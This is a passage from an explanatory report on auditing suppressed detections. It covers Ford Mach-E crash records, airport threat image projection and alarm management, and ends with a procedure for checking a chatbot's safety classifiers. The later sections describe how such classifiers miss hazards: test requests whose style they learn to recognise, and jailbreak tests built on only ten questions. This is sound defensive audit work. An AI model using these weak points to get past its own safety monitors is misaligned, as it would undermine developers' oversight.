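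The recorders in Ford's Mach-E store separately whether automatic emergency braking (AEB) was switched on and whether the car requested braking. The NTSB found this particularly useful because it distinguishes a system that the driver disabled from one that detected no hazard. In the Philadelphia crash, the car also recorded that its detection confidence was too low to brake, but not why, so the NTSB had to infer which sensor was responsible.

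Other gaps are easier to overlook. The car's software tracks several objects at once, but the module records only the one identified as the vehicle ahead. It records that the software requested a warning, but not whether the driver got one. When the software detects no vehicle, the module sets the vehicle type to "moving" by default, so a count of entries marked "moving" would include vehicles that weren't there.

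A log can't contain hazards that the system discarded before the point of recording. For example, a radar's constant false alarm rate (CFAR) stage removes weak echoes before the data reach the braking software. Recording should therefore start as early in the processing as storage allows. A short entry for each suppressed detection takes little space (a million one-kilobyte entries fill one gigabyte), but raw sensor data take far more, so a team may have to keep them for only a sample of events.

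### Sampling the log

Suppose the log contains a million suppressed events, ten of which were real hazards. If the team reviews 10,000 events at random, each hazard has a 1% chance of being among them, and the team has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. It would have to review about 260,000 events to raise that chance to 95%.

The team can do much better by looking where hazards are more likely. Two good signs are that a miss would have been severe and that the sensors disagreed, as when radar detects an object and the camera doesn't. A third is that a person reacted, such as by braking hard just after the system discarded a detection. The table shows an invented log in which 2% of events have one of these signs, and those events include six of the ten hazards.

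| Part of the log | Events | Real hazards | Events reviewed | Weight of each hazard found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a warning sign | 20,000 | 6 | 8,000 | 2.5 |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 490 |

The team still reviews 10,000 events, but now has a 95% chance of finding at least one hazard. If the signs are useless and the hazards are spread evenly through the log, the chance is about 10%, the same as with random sampling. So the team loses nothing by trying the signs, at least for finding hazards.

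To estimate the total, the team has to correct for the uneven sampling. It reviewed 40% of the first part, so each hazard found there counts as 2.5 hazards. It reviewed about one event in 490 in the second part, so each hazard found there counts as about 490. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it gives the right answer on average over many audits.

A single audit's estimate can be far off, though. The team would typically find two or three hazards in the first part and none in the second, and estimate a total of 5 to 7.5. In about one audit in 120, the team would find a hazard in the second part, and the estimate would jump to nearly 500. Sampling by warning signs therefore helps the team find hazards but doesn't reliably estimate how many there are. The 2,000 random events are still worth including, because without them the team could never discover a kind of hazard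 that its warning signs miss.

Reviewers also miss hazards, especially when there are as few as the two or three among the 8,000 events in the first part. The team can measure its reviewers' miss rate by mixing known hazards into their queue. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted hazards, an estimate of six real hazards rises to about 8.6 (6 ÷ 0.7), provided the planted ones are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

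### Inserting known hazards

Airports have planted hazards in this way for decades. With threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When a security officer reports a threat, the system shows whether it was artificial. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the added image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) compared officers' scores on inserted threats with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The scores came from 1.2 million inserted threats that 728 officers at a European airport examined over four years. Officers whose scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of success in the covert tests.

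However, the scores overstated how well officers detected real items. Officers caught 79% of the real items in covert tests, but a larger share of the inserted images. The average hit rate for those images reached about 90% in the later years. Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that officers who score 90% will detect 90% of actual threats.

One possible reason is that inserted threats can look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 officers 600 images from an airport's system, with and without the inserted threat. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which raised the detection rate by about 6.5 percentage points. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, the airport's officers would have missed 12.8% of inserted threats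 instead of 11.7%. The difference is only about one point, so if the two airports are similar, artificial appearance explains only a small part of the gap between inserted and real threats.

Differences in difficulty probably explain more. In Buser and colleagues' model, an officer with an average score would catch a gun in about 82% of the easiest covert tests and about 35% of the hardest, at the same checkpoint and with the same type of machine. The airport's quality team reviewed the difficulty ratings after it knew the results, which may have exaggerated this contrast. Even so, the team can learn little from a hit rate unless it also knows how hard the planted hazards were to detect.

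Familiarity may also have helped. The airport had to replace only a tenth of its threat images each year, and an officer who saw the average number would have seen each item about four or five times over the study. The data can't show whether officers got better at finding threats or just remembered the images.

As scores rose, the test became less informative about differences between officers. In the first half-year, 93 inserted images per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. By the last half-year it took 189, because nearly everyone scored well. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library representative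 of the items officers have to detect. These aims conflict, because a set that keeps getting harder no longer measures recall on typical hazards. A team could keep a stable set to track recall over time and a changing set to look for weaknesses.

The airport's system couldn't measure false alarms, so an officer who suspected every bag would have had a perfect score. A team that plants hazards needs to track the false-alarm rate as well.

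Planted hazards can reveal a setting that nobody remembers, though they won't keep a classifier alert as they might a person. On Guam, one simulated aircraft flying too low near the airport would have shown that the altitude warning didn't go off. At least some planted hazards should go through the live system, because a separate copy of the software with the correct settings would have passed the same test.

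Test requests for a chatbot's safety classifier can also look artificial. If a language model wrote both the classifier's training examples and the test requests, they may share a style that real users' requests lack, and the classifier could score well by recognising that style. A developer can check for this by training a simple model to tell the test requests from real ones about similar subjects. If it does so easily, the classifier's score is suspect.

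### The rule of three

A detector that catches every planted hazard may still miss some real ones. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n independent hazards is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, zero misses in 300 trials shows with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. The table shows how many hazards a test needs, depending on how many the detector misses.

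| Recall to demonstrate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The team needs this many hazards of each kind it cares about. A detector can have 99.9% recall on a test of 3,000 hazards but only about 90% on the 30 that are stopped vehicles. The team also has to choose the number in advance. If developers fix the detector after it misses a hazard and then repeat the same test, a perfect second result isn't good evidence, because they have tuned the detector to that test.

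Small tests are weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, a car that stops in all of seven test runs could still fail up to 35% of the time. Likewise, if a team reviews 10,000 random events from a log of a million and finds no hazards, the log could still contain as many as about 300.

The rule assumes independent trials, and near-copies are not independent. Anthropic's 2025 test of its classifiers used 5,681 jailbreak attempts, but they all targeted the same ten questions. If the classifiers had blocked every attempt, the miss rate for disguised versions of those ten questions would have been below about 0.05%. For other dangerous questions, the test would have been closer to a sample of ten, so the miss rate could have been as high as 26%, even if Anthropic had picked the ten at random.

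### Shadow mode and replay

A team can run a looser filter in shadow mode on live data, or replay stored data through it, without exposing anyone to its false alarms. Either way, reviewers need to check only the events that the current and looser filters treat differently.

Suppose a looser filter would raise all the alarms the current one does, plus 5,000 more a month. If reviewers find three real hazards among those 5,000, the looser filter adds about 1,700 false alarms for each extra hazard it catches. It is worth adopting if a miss is more than about 1,700 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is rough because it is based on only three hazards, but it is more useful than a count of complaints.

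Replay works best when the team loosens one rule at a time. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash tested many changes at once, so it couldn't show which helped.

The stored data also have to come from before the filter. NORAD had such data when it changed its velocity gates, but the Mach-E's crash records contain only the combined camera and radar result, so replaying them couldn't reveal a discarded radar echo.

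Replays become unreliable once the new version acts differently from the old one. If the new version brakes where the old one didn't, the rest of the recording still comes from a drive in which the car kept going. The team can learn when the car would have braked, but has to simulate what would have happened next. Stored chats have a similar limit, since they can't show what a user would have typed after a refusal.

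Teams can also run a detector in shadow mode and compare its output with what people did, as Tesla planned to do with its drivers. If a driver braked hard while the detector was silent, that suggests the detector missed a hazard. But this comparison doesn't reveal hazards that the driver also missed, as in both Ford crashes, so the manufacturer depends on crash records to find those.

### Test speeds, records and crash reports at Ford

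The 2022 Mach-E did well in tests with stopped cars, but the tests took place at much lower speeds than the crashes. According to the NTSB, the US government's New Car Assessment Program and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested automatic braking at up to 25 mph at the time, and Euro NCAP tested it at up to about 50 mph. The US government program also tested collision warnings, at up to 45 mph.

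The cars hit stationary vehicles at 72 and 75 mph. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car at 75 mph needs nine times the distance to stop as one at 25 mph and has to recognise the obstacle from much further away. Ford's cruise-control rule also applies only at higher speeds, so these tests would not have exposed it even with cruise control on. An audit has to test each suppression rule under the conditions where it applies.

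The crash records were incomplete. The main module saved nothing in the San Antonio crash. A loss of power may not be the reason, because police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. Ford's continuous data feed stopped five and a half minutes before that crash, and it captured none of the Philadelphia car's trip. The Philadelphia module saved camera images, but at only 120 by 160 pixels. None of the recorders stored whether the speed-limiting feature was on, although the NTSB named the way Ford integrated that feature as a contributing factor in Philadelphia.

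Investigators couldn't read much of the data without Ford's help, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier to read some of it. According to the NTSB, neither the agency nor the police could otherwise have determined whether the cars were in hands-free mode.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from NTSB investigators, even though its own systems had recorded signs of it. One data programme logged hands-free driving 23 seconds before the impact, and another recorded that the car began an emergency call two seconds after it. Ford could have used the two records together to identify the crash as one it had to report, because the first fell within NHTSA's 30-second limit. But it had not designed either programme for that purpose.

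Regulators have been slow to require better records. After the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that the US Department of Transportation define what data automated cars should record, and that NHTSA use that definition. Neither satisfied the NTSB. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required length of crash recordings from 5 to 20 seconds, but the rule still doesn't cover partial automation, and in 2025 the agency dropped a plan to consider adding it. The European Union has required new car models since July 2022 to record what their safety systems were doing before a crash.

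In its 2026 report, the NTSB replaced its old recommendations with new ones. It recommends that NHTSA

- require cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes;
- require them to record when the automation was available, when it refused to engage or activate, what alerts it gave and what faults it had;
- require driver monitoring that notices repeated short glances away from the road, and phones held in the driver's line of sight.

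It also recommends that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle. None of its recommendations to Ford concerns data recording.

The first two recommendations to NHTSA would help an audit most. The phrase "engagement and activation denial" could cover braking that the software evaluated and rejected, but the list doesn't explicitly include hazards that the sensors detected and the software ignored. If NHTSA adopts the recommendation without adding these hazards, investigators of the next such crash may again have to guess whether a filter was involved.

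### How factories and refineries govern silenced alarms

Chemical plants, refineries and other process industries have long had to manage alarms that someone has silenced. Two standards cover this, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and the international standard IEC 62682. ProcessOnline's *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* explains that the standard counts as suppression anything that keeps an alarm from the operator while the condition behind it is present. It allows three methods:

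- Shelving, in which an operator silences an alarm temporarily, for example because a faulty sensor keeps triggering it.
- Suppression by design, in which software silences an alarm when it has no meaning, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off.
- Taking an alarm out of service, usually for maintenance.

The controls depend on how the alarm was suppressed. Plants commonly put a timer on shelving, so the alarm comes back unless someone shelves it again. Taking an alarm out of service normally requires approval, and the plant may have to test the alarm before restoring it. The control system must also be able to list every alarm that is out of service, and ProcessOnline advises staff to review the list before they restart the equipment.

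IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* places these controls in a written "alarm philosophy", which sets out responsibilities, how the plant chooses its alarm settings and how shelving works. ISA guidance treats most suppression by design as an advanced method, alongside alarms whose settings change with the plant's state.

There is much more evidence that engineers consider these controls good practice than that the controls prevent accidents. For example, Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) attributes differences in alarm settings between operators to a lack of procedures for managing change. That is plausible, but the paper provides no measurements to support it, and Siemens sells control systems. A convincing test would compare accidents or missed alarms at similar plants with and without the controls, and it would need many plants because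 serious accidents are rare.

Guam's altitude warning suggests that the most important control is one that forces a decision about whether to keep a suppression. The FAA had a record and a review of sorts, since an evaluation had noted the inhibited zone two years before the crash, but nothing forced it to decide. If the inhibition had expired after, say, 90 days, someone would have had to renew it about eight times between that evaluation and the crash, and might have asked why it covered nearly the whole island's airspace. People can also renew out of habit, so the number of renewals is worth tracking.

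### A procedure for an AI developer

The same methods can work for the safety classifiers on a chatbot. Suppose a developer screens a billion exchanges a month with a two-stage system like Anthropic's, whose first stage scores 5.5% of traffic as suspicious and sends it to the second stage. If the system flags 0.05% of all traffic, the second stage clears about 54.5 million of the exchanges it receives, and these are the suppressed detections. The second stage never scores the other 945 million exchanges.

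| Step | What the developer does | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Log | Records both scores, the thresholds, the software version and every rule that cleared each of the 54.5 million exchanges | Cases: gaps in Ford's records left the NTSB unable to answer basic questions |
| 2. Sample | Reviews 10,000 of them a month, 8,000 chosen by severity and by disagreement between the two stages and 2,000 at random, then reweights | The mathematics is sound, but whether disagreement points to dangerous requests is untested |
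| 3. Check the rest | Runs the second classifier on a random 1% of the 945 million, without acting on the result | One case: Anthropic found missed content by looking at unflagged traffic |
| 4. Plant hazards | Sends known dangerous requests of each kind through the live system and into the reviewers' queue | Good for people: Buser and colleagues found that scores predict performance on real threats but overstate it. Untested for classifiers |
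| 5. State the limits | Reports the highest plausible miss rate for each kind of hazard, counting near-copies as one | Mathematical, if the tests are independent and realistic |
| 6. Replay | Runs stored traffic through the old and new settings before each change, one rule at a time | Cases: NORAD and Uber |
| 7. Set an expiry date | Gives every exclusion rule and raised threshold an owner, an approver and a date on which it lapses | Common practice in process industries, with little measured evidence |
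| 8. Trace real harm | Looks up each reported incident in the log to find what stopped the alarm | Cases: Ford heard of both crashes late and by chance |

Most of this audit is affordable. At a minute each, reviewing 10,000 exchanges takes about 167 hours a month, or one full-time reviewer. The random check in step 3 adds about 9.5 million runs of the second classifier, increasing its workload by 17%. Planting hazards may be harder. To show 99% recall on each of 20 kinds of hazard, the developer needs about 6,000 distinct requests, and only a few experts can write realistic ones for subjects such as biological weapons. Those requests are also dangerous to store, so the developer may have to accept a weaker guarantee on the most serious hazards.

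Privacy limits the other steps. Reviewers would read conversations that users thought were private, most of them harmless. A developer can remove names, delete the text after a few weeks and keep only the scores, but deleted text can't be replayed. The developer therefore has to keep the text for at least as long as it usually takes to learn of a serious incident, or the text needed for step 8 will be gone. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the shooting came eight months after OpenAI banned the account.

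A developer who can't do everything should start with the log, because a team can sample or replay old data later only if it stored that data. The developer should also decide in advance what will happen when the audit finds a hazard. One workable policy is to reconsider any suppression rule that hid a severe hazard, and to end that rule after 30 days unless someone outside the team that tunes the classifier approves it again.
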